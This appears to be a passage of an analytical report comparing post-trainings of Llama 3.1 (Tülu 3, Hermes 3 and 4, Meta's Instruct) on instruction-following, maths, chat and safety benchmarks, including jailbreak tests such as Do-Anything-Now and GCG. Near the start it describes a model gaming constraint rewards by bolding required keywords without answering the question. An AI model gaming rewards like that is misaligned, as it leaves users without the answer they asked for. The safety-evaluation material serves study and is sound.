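Pyatkin and colleagues improved the 8B Tülu 3 model's instruction following by running a new round of RLVR on the version trained through DPO. Each prompt carried several constraints, and a program rewarded the model for each one it met. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. Adding more of IFEval's own constraints to the training mix helped on IFEval but had less effect on IFBench, which fits the earlier ablation.

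The training that produced this gain also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3, and GPT-4.1 rated the new model's answers lower when it judged them without regard to the constraints. In one example, the prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords and highlighted passages. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not answer the question.

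To counter this, the team added a reward model that scores the answer as a whole. With V as the reward for the constraints, S as the reward model's score and α as a threshold set at 7, the final reward is

- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > α
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ α
- V, if V ≤ 0

An answer that meets a constraint but reads badly now receives a lower reward. After 1,100 training steps with this reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score was back at 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1, but the IFBench score had reached only 30, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints was lost.

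Pyatkin and colleagues also applied the constraint training directly to the Llama 3.1 8B base, without SFT or DPO first. That model scored 54.1 on IFBench, well above the one that started from Tülu 3. It also reasoned at length before answering and had five times the token limit, which may account for the difference. A model can score high on IFBench without being a good assistant. The Qwen 2.5 7B base, trained the same way, scored 53.7 on IFBench but only 15.3 on GSM8K.

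Researchers now usually pair IFEval with IFBench, a harder test, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) does. But IFBench's constraints are public, so developers can train towards them as they did with IFEval's. *LIFT* (2026) already proposes a successor, with constraints on what a response contains and constraints that apply to only part of it.

### LaTeX answers and failing code

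The largest gap in the suite is on DeepMind Mathematics at 70B, where Tülu 3 trails by 12.6 points. Without this test, Meta's average lead at 70B would shrink from 4.1 points to under 3.

Lambert and colleagues think formatting is mainly to blame. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use, and Tülu 3 learned to write that way. The DeepMind Mathematics prompt calls for plain notation, such as x**2 for a square, but Tülu 3 often used LaTeX anyway. According to the team, this interfered with the model's reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss answers.

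The scores after each training stage fit this account. Between SFT and the final 70B model, MATH rose from 53.7 to 63.0 while DeepMind Mathematics stayed at about 50. The 8B model gained 12.2 points on MATH and 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Some of the deficit may therefore come from the scoring program rather than weaker mathematics, but the team doesn't report how many correct answers the program missed. Answering in LaTeX when a user asked for plain notation is also arguably a fault in the response.

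The coding results are harder to explain. BigCodeBench-Hard counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 23 of the 148 tasks, while Tülu 3 8B solved 17 after SFT, 14 after DPO and 11 in its final version. The 70B model went from 18 tasks to 32, so Lambert and colleagues' claim that the later stages improved coding on the harder unseen test is true only of that model. On HumanEval, the development test for the same skill, the 8B model lost just over two points between SFT and the final version, so the development results gave little indication of its decline on BigCodeBench-Hard.

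### Why HREF and AlpacaEval disagree

On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu 3 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 34.5 to 24.2. On HREF it loses 32.7 to 38.5, and because HREF has more than 4,000 prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance.

For its *HREF* test (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Ai2 hired people to write 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, with a good answer to each. The model under test answers each instruction, and a judge compares its answer with one from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. A win counts as one point and a tie as half. Ai2 keeps the test questions private because public ones tend to leak. AlpacaEval prompts, for example, have turned up in datasets of real chats that other teams train on.

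The judging method depends on the category. In seven categories, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct compares the two answers while also seeing a human one. In brainstorming and summarisation, it judges without the human answer, because seeing it didn't help. For open questions and fact checking, a small language model measures which answer is closer to the human one. To choose these methods, Lyu and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs of answers. The combination agreed with the majority of three annotators 69.4% of the time, against 67.0% for the remaining annotator. The 69.4% is somewhat too high as an estimate, since the team used the same pairs to pick the best method for each category and to measure agreement.

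The results by category explain much of the disagreement with AlpacaEval:

| HREF category | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 46.7 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Generation (poems, letters and so on) | 36.3 | 35.6 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Combining several documents | 35.8 | 41.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.9 | 21.0 | 43.3 | 28.7 |
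| Questions about a given text | 40.6 | 23.5 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 39.3 | 21.9 | 57.1 | 26.0 |
| Open questions | 79.4 | 58.8 | 84.3 | 58.3 |

In free writing the two are close, and Tülu 3 sometimes leads. It falls behind mostly on tasks where a good answer is short and close to a source. DPO seems to have caused much of this pattern. With DPO, the 8B model's win rate fell from 53.9% to 19.9% on numerical data and rose from 1.5% to 40.9% on brainstorming. These changes would help the model on a benchmark with more open-ended requests, but they count against it on HREF, which has a broader mix of tasks.

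The judges differ as well. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, which may favor Tülu 3's style because Tülu 3 was trained on many GPT-4o answers. HREF could be biased the other way, because its judge is one of the two models in the 70B comparison and the baseline it compares answers against is a larger version of that model. Lyu and colleagues show that this judge agrees with people better than GPT-4 Turbo does and is less affected by length, but these results are averages over many models and don't rule out a preference for Meta's models.

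The open-question category offers a partial check because no Llama model judges it. Meta leads there by more than 20 points, but the category may mainly reward brevity. Dolly, a much weaker early chat model, scored 75.5, above both versions of Tülu 3. Using a judge from neither family would make the comparison clearer.

The size of Meta's lead at 70B is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues report an HREF score of 49.8 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while the Tülu 3 paper reports 45.6. The other three scores match. The higher score would widen Meta's lead from 3.3 points to 7.5, and neither paper explains the difference.

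### Whether Meta had already seen the tests

Lambert and colleagues point out that the tests are known to be unseen only for Tülu 3. Meta may have used GPQA, MMLU-Pro, AGIEval, DeepMind Mathematics or BigCodeBench while developing Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the model's training data is private. The concern is reasonable because Meta published results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so its team ran those two at some point.

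Prior exposure could explain Meta's lead on at most four of the seven tests, since Tülu 3 wins GPQA and Ai2 created IFEval-OOD and HREF after Llama 3.1 came out. Meta's lead on those last two tests is slightly larger than its lead across all seven (3.8 points against 3.2 for the 8B models, and 5.0 against 4.1 for the 70B models). If prior exposure were the main reason for the lead, it should be smaller on these two. This evidence is not conclusive, because HREF uses a Llama model as its judge, but the 70B result on IFEval-OOD doesn't depend on a judge, since programs that Ai2 wrote do the scoring.

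### Measurements from outside Ai2

Ai2 ran every test described so far, which makes this result more believable because the institute reported that its own model lost. Independent results would still help, but there are few. According to Ai2's model card *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT*, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave the 70B model 80.5 on IFEval after SFT, close to the 82.1 that Ai2 measured. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the leaderboard gave 42.0 and Ai2 measured 82.7, because the two harnesses prompt and score that test differently. The card covers an intermediate checkpoint and has no Llama score for comparison on either test.

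The unseen suite doesn't cover long documents, tool use or languages other than English, and a search found no outside comparison of the same pairs in these areas. It also found no count of human votes from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, although the LMArena leaderboard may include one. Human votes would be especially useful for chat quality, where the two model judges disagree about which 8B model is better.

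## Three post-trainings of Llama 3.1 405B

In Lambert and colleagues' tests at 8B and 70B, Tülu 3 averaged higher than Meta's models over the whole development suite but lower over the unseen suite. The largest Llama 3.1 base model has 405 billion parameters, and few outside teams can afford to train it. Nous Research, a US developer of open-weight models, post-trained it for Hermes 3 in August 2024, and Ai2 did the same for Tülu 3 405B in January 2025. Ai2 tested both models and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct in the same harness, so the scores of three post-trainings of the same base are comparable.

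### What Nous Research trained Hermes 3 to do

Nous Research wanted a steerable model, one whose behaviour users can set through instructions. They do this mainly through the system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives an example in which the system prompt requires Shakespearean prose and the user asks how often the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Hermes 3 gives the right number in mock-Elizabethan English. The team designed the training data to make the model follow such prompts exactly, and argues that guardrails belong in the software around a model.

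Meta trained for steerability too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators wrote system prompts and then talked to the model to see how consistently it followed them, and Meta used the resulting preferences in SFT and DPO. Nous Research went further by deleting refusals from its training data, because it wanted a model that doesn't turn down instructions on moral grounds. Deleting them also lowers the model's score on safety tests.

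The Hermes 3 data mix is small, at about 390 million tokens, of which 270 million are responses that count towards training. General instructions make up 61% of the mix, mathematics 6.7%, role-play 6.1% and code 4.5%. Training the 405B model on four passes through the data took 2,086 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours on 128 GPUs. Teknium and colleagues also tried DPO, which helped the 8B model a little but made almost no difference at the larger sizes, so Hermes 3 405B uses SFT alone.

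Nous Research released the weights immediately, but public information about the training data is incomplete. The 2024 report describes the mix by category and cites one public source, a set of examples of models calling outside tools. Willison, in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, noted that a full training set of over a million examples had been released, but that set belongs to an older model series. By August 2025, Nous Research was linking to a dataset on Hugging Face called Hermes-3-Dataset. It is unclear when that dataset went online or whether it contains the whole mix.

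The company's figures for the size of the mix don't agree either. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B*, a later model card, puts the Hermes 3 data at 1.2 billion tokens. That figure may include repeats, since three passes over 390 million tokens come to about 1.2 billion. Until someone settles this, Hermes 3 can't count as a fully open recipe as Tülu 3 does.

### What Ai2 changed at 405B

Ai2 trained the 405B model in the same three stages as the smaller Tülu 3 models and mainly changed the last one, RLVR. Lambert and colleagues needed 256 GPUs running in parallel, and hardware failures forced them to restart fairly often. Because each run took so much compute, they tuned few settings. Instead, they followed earlier Llama and Tülu work in using lower learning rates for larger models, so that the weights change less at each step.

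During RLVR, the smaller models were trained on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval's constraints. For the 405B model, the team used only the MATH training set. They dropped GSM8K because the model already did so well on it after DPO, and the constraints because they had helped little in early runs. In its announcement, *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2 hypothesises that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data.

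In each RLVR step, 16 GPUs generated answers for about 550 seconds, and the other 240 trained the model on them for about 1,500 seconds. Copying the new weights took another 25 seconds. To save compute, the team used an 8B model to estimate how much reward an answer was likely to earn. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps. The team stopped the run after 75 steps for lack of compute, while the score was still rising. The published settings list 300,000 answers in batches of 1,856, or about 160 steps, which suggests that the team planned a longer run.

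Ai2 also reports that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at the smaller sizes, with gains over the DPO checkpoints of 7.4 points at 405B, 0.7 at 70B and 1.7 at 8B. But DPO had already raised the scores by 8.6 points at 70B and 10.5 at 8B, while lowering the 405B score from 63.4 to 59.9. About half of the RLVR gain at 405B therefore made up for what DPO had lost, and RLVR at that size trained the model only on MATH.

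The paper and Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*, differ on two settings needed to repeat the run. The paper lists a response length of 1,024 tokens and one round of updates per batch, while the model card lists 2,048 tokens and four rounds.

### Where the 1.7-point lead comes from

The table gives the results from Lambert and colleagues. PopQA consists of factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure, and HumanEval+ adds test cases to HumanEval.

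| Test | Tülu 3 405B | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Hermes 3 405B | Tülu 3 minus Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.0 | 88.0 | 84.9 | −1.0 |
| PopQA | 55.5 | 52.9 | 54.2 | +2.6 |
| BBH | 88.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 | +1.5 |
| MATH | 67.3 | 66.6 | 58.4 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 95.4 | 92.7 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval | 95.9 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.9 | 90.3 | 86.9 | +2.6 |
| IFEval | 86.0 | 88.4 | 81.9 | −2.4 |
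| AlpacaEval 2 | 51.4 | 38.5 | 30.2 | +12.9 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 86.8 | 65.8 | −0.1 |
| Average | 80.7 | 79.0 | 73.5 | +1.7 |

Across the ten benchmarks, Tülu 3 scores a total of 16.9 points higher than Meta's model, and 12.9 of those points come from AlpacaEval 2. Its lead on the other nine averages about 0.4 points. Meta's model scores higher on IFEval and MMLU.

A lead of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The 2.6-point gap on HumanEval+ is about four of 164 tasks, and Meta's 2.4-point lead on IFEval is only slightly more than one standard error. The differences on PopQA and MMLU, which favor different models, are more likely to be real because each benchmark has around 14,000 questions.

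Tülu 3's small lead on the nine rows also depends on the final stage, RLVR. After DPO, it trailed Meta's model on these rows by about 0.5 points on average. RLVR turned this deficit into the 0.4-point lead, mostly by raising the MATH score, and it used problems from MATH's training set.

Tülu 3 405B's lead on AlpacaEval 2 comes from DPO, which raised its score from 30.4 to 49.8. The lead is far too large to be chance, but it is less certain that it means better answers, because the smaller Tülu 3 models also led on AlpacaEval 2 but scored below Meta's on HREF.

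The same check can't be made at 405B because the published results on the unseen suite stop at 70B. At 70B, Tülu 3 led by 2.1 points on the development tests but trailed on the unseen suite, so a 1.7-point lead on ten development tests is poor evidence that Tülu 3 405B would win on new ones. The ten tests also leave out two from the smaller models' suite, TruthfulQA and DROP (questions about a passage). At 70B, Tülu 3 led by 0.8 points on TruthfulQA and trailed by 2.7 on DROP.

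Lambert and colleagues correctly state that the model surpasses Meta's on many standard benchmarks, as it is ahead on six of the ten. The more cautious reading is that an open recipe, with little tuning and an unfinished last stage, produced a model that roughly equalled Meta's on these tests and scored much higher with one automatic judge.

### How to read Hermes 3's lower average

Hermes 3 averages 5.5 points below Meta's model, and the safety row accounts for more than a third of the total difference. Without that row, Hermes 3 averages 74.4 and Meta's model averages 78.1. Hermes 3 is ahead only on PopQA and BBH, both by small margins.

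Hermes 3's lack of a preference stage probably explains part of the remaining gap. After SFT alone, Tülu 3 405B scored 30.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 82.4 on IFEval, almost the same as Hermes 3's 30.2 and 81.9. Nous Research had found DPO hardly worth using at this size, whereas Ai2 gained 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 from it. The two teams used DPO differently. Nous Research trained only a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and judged the result on its own choice of benchmarks. Mathematics is a separate matter, because Tülu 3 was already 5 points ahead of Hermes 3 on MATH after SFT.

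Hermes 3 does better in Nous Research's own tests. On its website, Nous Research claims "comparable and superior performance to Llama 3.1", and in the technical report Hermes 3 405B leads Meta's model on 9 of 17 tests. However, the team used ten of these tests to choose which training checkpoint to keep. Hermes 3 leads on six of those ten and on three of the other seven. Its wins are mostly on multiple-choice tests of common sense and school knowledge, such as HellaSwag and ARC, and Ai2's table has none of these.

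Where the two teams ran similar tests, they mostly agree on the order:

| Test at 405B | Nous Research: Hermes 3 / Meta | Ai2: Hermes 3 / Meta |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.0 / 86.1 | 84.9 / 88.0 |
| IFEval | 84.9 / 87.1 | 81.9 / 88.4 |
| MATH (Nous Research: hardest level only) | 30.9 / 36.0 | 58.4 / 66.6 |
| BBH | 75.4 / 76.3 | 87.7 / 87.1 |

On some tests, each team measured a better result for its own model or for another competitor of its rival, but BBH is the only test on which the leading model depends on which team ran it, and the two models are nearly tied there. The different overall verdicts therefore come more from the choice of tests than from the way the teams ran them.

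At 70B the gap is similar. Ai2's model card gives Hermes 3 an average of 68.3 over twelve tests and Meta's model 73.4. The later version of the Tülu 3 paper raises Meta's average to 74.1 because Ai2 corrected the Meta model's BBH score from 73.8 to 83.0. On the card, Hermes 3 trails by 18.6 points on safety, 14.5 on MATH and 12.0 on IFEval, which together account for three quarters of the net difference.

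An average like this gives every test the same weight. A model earns points on safety tests largely by refusing, and Nous Research had deliberately removed refusals. No test in the suite measures whether a model stays in character through a long conversation, although Nous Research used about as many training tokens for role-play as for mathematics. A model can therefore get a lower average while doing what its developer intended.

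This defence doesn't cover every row. IFEval measures a skill close to the stated aim of Hermes 3, and Meta's model scores higher on it at all three sizes, even in Nous Research's own tests. At 8B, Meta's model scores 80.2 and Hermes 3 scores 62.3. Teknium and colleagues also advertise strong reasoning, so the MATH deficit counts against them too. Their report relies on sample conversations to demonstrate steerability through system prompts, but these can't show whether Hermes 3 is more steerable than Meta's model.

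The system prompt may also have affected the scores. Teknium and colleagues warn that the 405B model is so sensitive to the system prompt that it doesn't always act as a helpful assistant when the prompt is empty. If Ai2 ran its tests without a system prompt, the results may understate what Hermes 3 can do with a suitable one.

### Hermes 4 on the same base

In August 2025, Nous Research released Hermes 4, a new post-training of the 70B and 405B bases. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of about 5 million samples and 19 billion tokens, nearly 50 times the token count reported for Hermes 3. About 3.5 million of the samples contain reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Users can switch this reasoning on or off.

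Much of the ordinary instruction data began as web text. One step might turn an encyclopedia article into a rap song, and the next might write a task about the song. A model then answered the task, and another model judged the answer and sent it back for revision if it failed. For the reasoning data, the team sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that passed an automatic check. The checks resemble those in RLVR, but the model only learned to imitate the solutions that passed. One set of tasks came from the constraint data that Ai2 had published with Tülu 3. Training the 405B model took 71,616 GPU-hours on newer GPUs than those used for Hermes 3, which took 2,086.

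The capability results omit Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, so the report does not directly compare capabilities with Meta's post-training. The other models in the 405B table are Cogito 405B, two DeepSeek models and Qwen3 235B. A model listed as "Llama 3.1 405B" appears only in a test of refusals.

Hermes 4 405B can be compared only roughly with Meta's post-trained model because their scores come from different harnesses. With reasoning, Hermes 4 scored 96.2 on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, while Ai2 measured 66.6 for Meta's model on MATH. Without reasoning, Hermes 4 scored 73.8. The large gap with reasoning is probably real, but much of it is due to Hermes 4's later release. Some of its reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which didn't exist when Meta released Llama 3.1. On IFEval, Hermes 4 scored 81.5 with reasoning and 84.9 without, both below the 88.4 that Ai2 measured for Meta's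 model.

Cogito 405B may be a closer comparison, since its size suggests that it also descends from Llama 3.1 405B. With reasoning, Hermes 4 scored 81.9 on AIME 2024 and Cogito scored 40.8. Without reasoning, Hermes 4 trailed Cogito on both MMLU (73.6 to 90.4) and Arena-Hard (53.5 to 82.8). Hermes 4's recipe seems to have produced a model that is strong when it reasons but rather weak as an ordinary assistant.

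Nous Research has since built Hermes 4.3 on a different base, Seed-OSS-36B-Base. For the Hermes 4 evaluation, it published its modified test software and all the models' answers, so an outside team with enough hardware could still add Meta's model to the table.

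## Safety scores of Tülu 3, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct

Tülu 3 clearly leads Llama 3.1 Instruct on safety at the smaller sizes, but the two nearly tie at 405B. The scores below are six-test averages from Lambert and colleagues.

| Size | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 85.5 | 75.2 | no score |
| 70B | 88.3 | 76.5 | 57.9 |
| 405B | 86.7 | 86.8 | 65.8 |

Tülu 3's safety lead adds almost a point to its average over the development suite at 8B and 70B. The lead needs more checking than most scores in that suite because Ai2 created much of Tülu 3's safety training data, two of the six safety tests, and the classifier that scores all six.

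### What the six tests measure

Four of the tests score a model only on whether it refuses harmful requests:

- HarmBench has 321 plainly worded requests, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright violations.
- Do-Anything-Now has 300 prompts that combine HarmBench requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to set aside its safety training.
- JailbreakTrigger has 400 prompts based on 13 jailbreak methods.
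- WildGuardTest has 1,725 items, 55% of them plain and the rest disguised. Some are harmless, but these presumably don't count, because the score is a refusal rate.

The other two also test for over-refusal. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, and the score is the share of all 450 that the model handles correctly. WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written in the same style. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later Ai2 model, scores this test by averaging the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones. If Ai2 scored Tülu 3 the same way, a model would get 50 by refusing either everything or nothing.

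Under these rules, the six-test average strongly favours refusal. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on four tests, 44.4 on XSTest and 50 on WildJailbreakTest, for an average of 82.4. That is higher than Meta's model scored at 8B or 70B, and only a few points below Tülu 3.

Tülu 3's XSTest scores show that it did not get its lead by refusing everything. The 8B model scored 93.3, which leaves about 30 mistakes in 450 prompts. Even if every mistake was a refusal of a safe prompt, the model still answered 88% of the safe prompts. Its score of 78.8 on WildJailbreakTest is weaker evidence, because the model could have refused up to 42% of the disguised harmless requests and still earned that score.

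### How the WildGuard classifier scores an answer

Each model answers each prompt once, and a classifier called WildGuard decides whether the answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why refusal should be judged separately from harm. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), a helpful answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a classifier that detected only harm could not tell them apart.

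WildGuard makes some mistakes in detecting refusals. On labelled answers to XSTest prompts, it had an F1 score of 92.8, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4 and 71.0 for a simple search for refusal phrases. F1 combines the share of reported refusals that are real with the share of real refusals that the classifier finds. Errors of this size could shift a score by a few points, but they would explain a ten-point lead only if they strongly favoured one model.

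There is some reason to check for such a bias, because WildGuard and Tülu 3 were both trained on prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. However, Tülu 3 was trained on new answers from GPT-4o, while the answers used to train WildGuard came from several models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct. WildGuard's training data therefore included refusals by a model closely related to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Human labels on a sample of both models' answers would be a better check.

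### Scores on each test

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 94.7 | 82.8 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 54.7 |
| XSTest | 93.3 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.5 | 86.2 | 98.9 | 81.3 | 66.6 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 85.5 | 78.8 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 56.3 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 62.0 | 45.0 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 26.7 |
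| WildJailbreakTest | 78.8 | 65.6 | 86.2 | 59.2 | 53.8 |

Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct in 11 of the 12 comparisons. At 8B, its XSTest lead is only about three prompts and could easily be due to chance, but its HarmBench lead is nearly five standard errors.

Meta's one win, on Do-Anything-Now at 70B, is also too large to dismiss as noise. The 12.3-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, although the prompts reuse jailbreak texts, so they are less independent than the standard error formula assumes. It is unclear why Meta's 70B model scored 35 points higher than its 8B model on this test but lower on the other five.

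At 405B, Lambert and colleagues report only the six-test average. Llama 3.1 Instruct's average is 10.3 points higher than at 70B, and Tülu 3's is 1.6 points lower, so Tülu 3's lead disappears mainly because Llama improved. The two models tie on the average but could still differ widely on individual tests.

For the 8B models, Lambert and colleagues also break down the HarmBench refusal rates by type of harm:

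| Type of harm | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Harassment and bullying | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| General harm | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Cybercrime and intrusion | 96.2 | 76.9 |
| Misinformation | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| Copyright violations | 100.0 | 75.0 |

On HarmBench, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are level on weapons and harassment, and Tülu 3's lead comes mostly from cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. WildGuardTest shows a similar pattern. Llama refused 64.6% of requests about cyberattacks and 51.2% of requests for misleading information, while Tülu 3 refused more than 95% of both. How much Tülu 3's HarmBench lead matters depends partly on how a reader ranks these harms, and it would matter little to a developer worried mainly about weapons.

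Hermes 3 scores lower than Llama 3.1 Instruct on every test except XSTest. It answered almost three quarters of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, and its WildJailbreakTest score is close to the 50 that a model would get by refusing nothing. Hermes 3 can still refuse, even though Nous Research deleted refusals from its training data. Its XSTest score of 89.3 means it made about 48 mistakes, so it must have refused at least 152 of the test's 200 unsafe prompts.

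### Why the scores fall after SFT

Tülu 3 was at its safest, by these tests, after the first training stage. The table follows the 8B model through all three.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final (after RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
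| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Do-Anything-Now accounts for more than half of the net fall, and JailbreakTrigger for most of the rest. The 70B model's average also fell, from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. Its Do-Anything-Now score after SFT was 93.7, well above the 80.0 of Meta's model, but DPO cut it to 69.0. At 405B, DPO lowered the average only from 87.7 to 85.5, and RLVR then raised it to 86.7.

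How Ai2 built its preference pairs could explain much of the drop in safety score during DPO. GPT-4o rated each candidate answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average was preferred. None of these criteria concerns harm, and a refusal could get low marks for helpfulness and instruction following because it doesn't do what the user asked. A harmful answer could therefore be preferred over a refusal. Such pairs were possible because Ai2 took some DPO prompts from its safety datasets, and some candidate answers came from older models such as Falcon 7B.

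GPT-4o may well have rated harmful answers lower anyway. The preference data is public, so anyone can test this explanation directly by counting how often a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal.

An early experiment suggests that a different judge would not have helped. The team trained models with DPO on ratings from five judges, and the models' safety scores all fell between 61.6 and 62.8. If the judges used the same criteria, a weakness in those criteria explains this result better than a weakness in GPT-4o.

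DPO may also have made the 8B model more willing to answer in general, which would explain why its XSTest score rose while it refused fewer disguised requests. Nemotron 70B shows a similar change. Nvidia made it by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further, so this isn't a same-base comparison, but Meta's model provides the scores from before that training. XSTest rose from 87.1 to 92.0 and HarmBench from 80.6 to 84.4, while Do-Anything-Now fell from 80.0 to 36.3. AlpacaEval 2 nearly doubled, from 33.4 to 66.1. Training for answers that judges like seems to have weakened both models' resistance to jailbreaks, although DPO had reduced toxic language in Tülu 2.

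The team's selection rules also allowed safety to fall, because it is only one of twelve scores in the development average that guided the choice of DPO data. At 8B, the 5.9-point fall in safety lowered that average by 0.5, while the gain on AlpacaEval 2 raised it by 1.8. For RLVR, the team picked the 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, and none of the rewards in that stage encouraged refusals.

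Some of the SFT data may weaken safety too. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) searched the Tülu 3 SFT mix for harmless-seeming examples that push a model towards unsafe behaviour. They computed each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients of known unsafe responses. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched most closely.

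GCG, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the remaining data. The removed examples included failed attempts to use tools, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues trained their own models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, so the result applies to Ai2's data and not its finished models. It doesn't explain the fall in safety scores after DPO, but it suggests that models with high scores after SFT still had weaknesses that Ai2's six tests didn't detect, because those tests use fixed prompts and GCG searches for new ones.

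### Training data from the same source as the tests

The SFT mix contained 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline, with harmless counterparts to prevent over-refusal. Together, these three datasets made up about 12% of the mix. When Lambert and colleagues left them out, the 8B model's safety score after SFT fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the other eleven scores each changed by less than two points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored almost the same, at 75.2, so this data probably accounts for all of Tülu 3's safety lead at 8B.

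However, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix also supply two of the six tests. Rao and colleagues split off WildGuardTest from the same synthetic data they used for training. Its prompts cover the same 13 kinds of harm and use jailbreak tactics from the same collection. Tülu 3 was therefore trained on prompts closely related to the test prompts, while Llama 3.1 Instruct, as far as anyone outside Meta knows, was not.

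Leaving these two tests out gives a rough measure of the advantage:

| Tülu 3's lead over Llama 3.1 Instruct | All six tests | Without WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| 70B | 11.8 | 6.5 |

The lead barely changes at 8B but shrinks by nearly half at 70B. Part of the 70B drop comes from Do-Anything-Now, where Meta's model scores higher and which now counts for a quarter of the average instead of a sixth.

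The other four tests aren't fully independent of the training data either. Rao and colleagues modelled some of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix on the ten categories in XSTest. Lambert and colleagues found that the original WildGuardMix overlapped with 39.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts and 19.0% of JailbreakTrigger. The ChatGPT conversations in WildChat overlapped with 54.0% of Do-Anything-Now, presumably because users had tried the same well-known jailbreaks.

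Ai2 responds that it removed these overlaps before training. Using the same word matching as for its other data, it deleted 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of WildChat. It adds that the tests use only the prompts from the two safety datasets and that the classifier scores the model's new answers, so a model can't succeed by reciting memorised reference answers.

The defence covers copied prompts but not new prompts of a familiar kind. The team tried matching prompts by meaning but gave it up because the method could not distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. Removing all similar prompts would also defeat the purpose of safety training, which consists largely of practice on the kinds of request the model should refuse. The lead on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest is real for familiar kinds of request, but it is poor evidence about other kinds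 of harmful request.

HarmBench is better evidence because WildJailbreak overlapped with only 6.3% of it before cleaning. Tülu 3 leads on HarmBench by 11.9 points at 8B and 17.2 at 70B, so its advantage on plain harmful requests looks reliable. Its resistance to jailbreaks is less certain, given the 70B result on Do-Anything-Now.

An unseen safety test would have helped most, but safety is the one skill Ai2 left out of its unseen suite. Ai2 later added four safety tests to its evaluation of Olmo 3, including ToxiGen and StrongReject, which also tests refusal. A brief search for independent safety tests of Tülu 3, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct from 2025 or 2026 found none, though some may exist.

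### Filters outside the model

Meta pairs its Llama models with a separate filter, Llama Guard, which classifies both the user's request and the model's response as safe or unsafe. In such a system, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it:

harmful answers shown = share the model answers × share the filter misses

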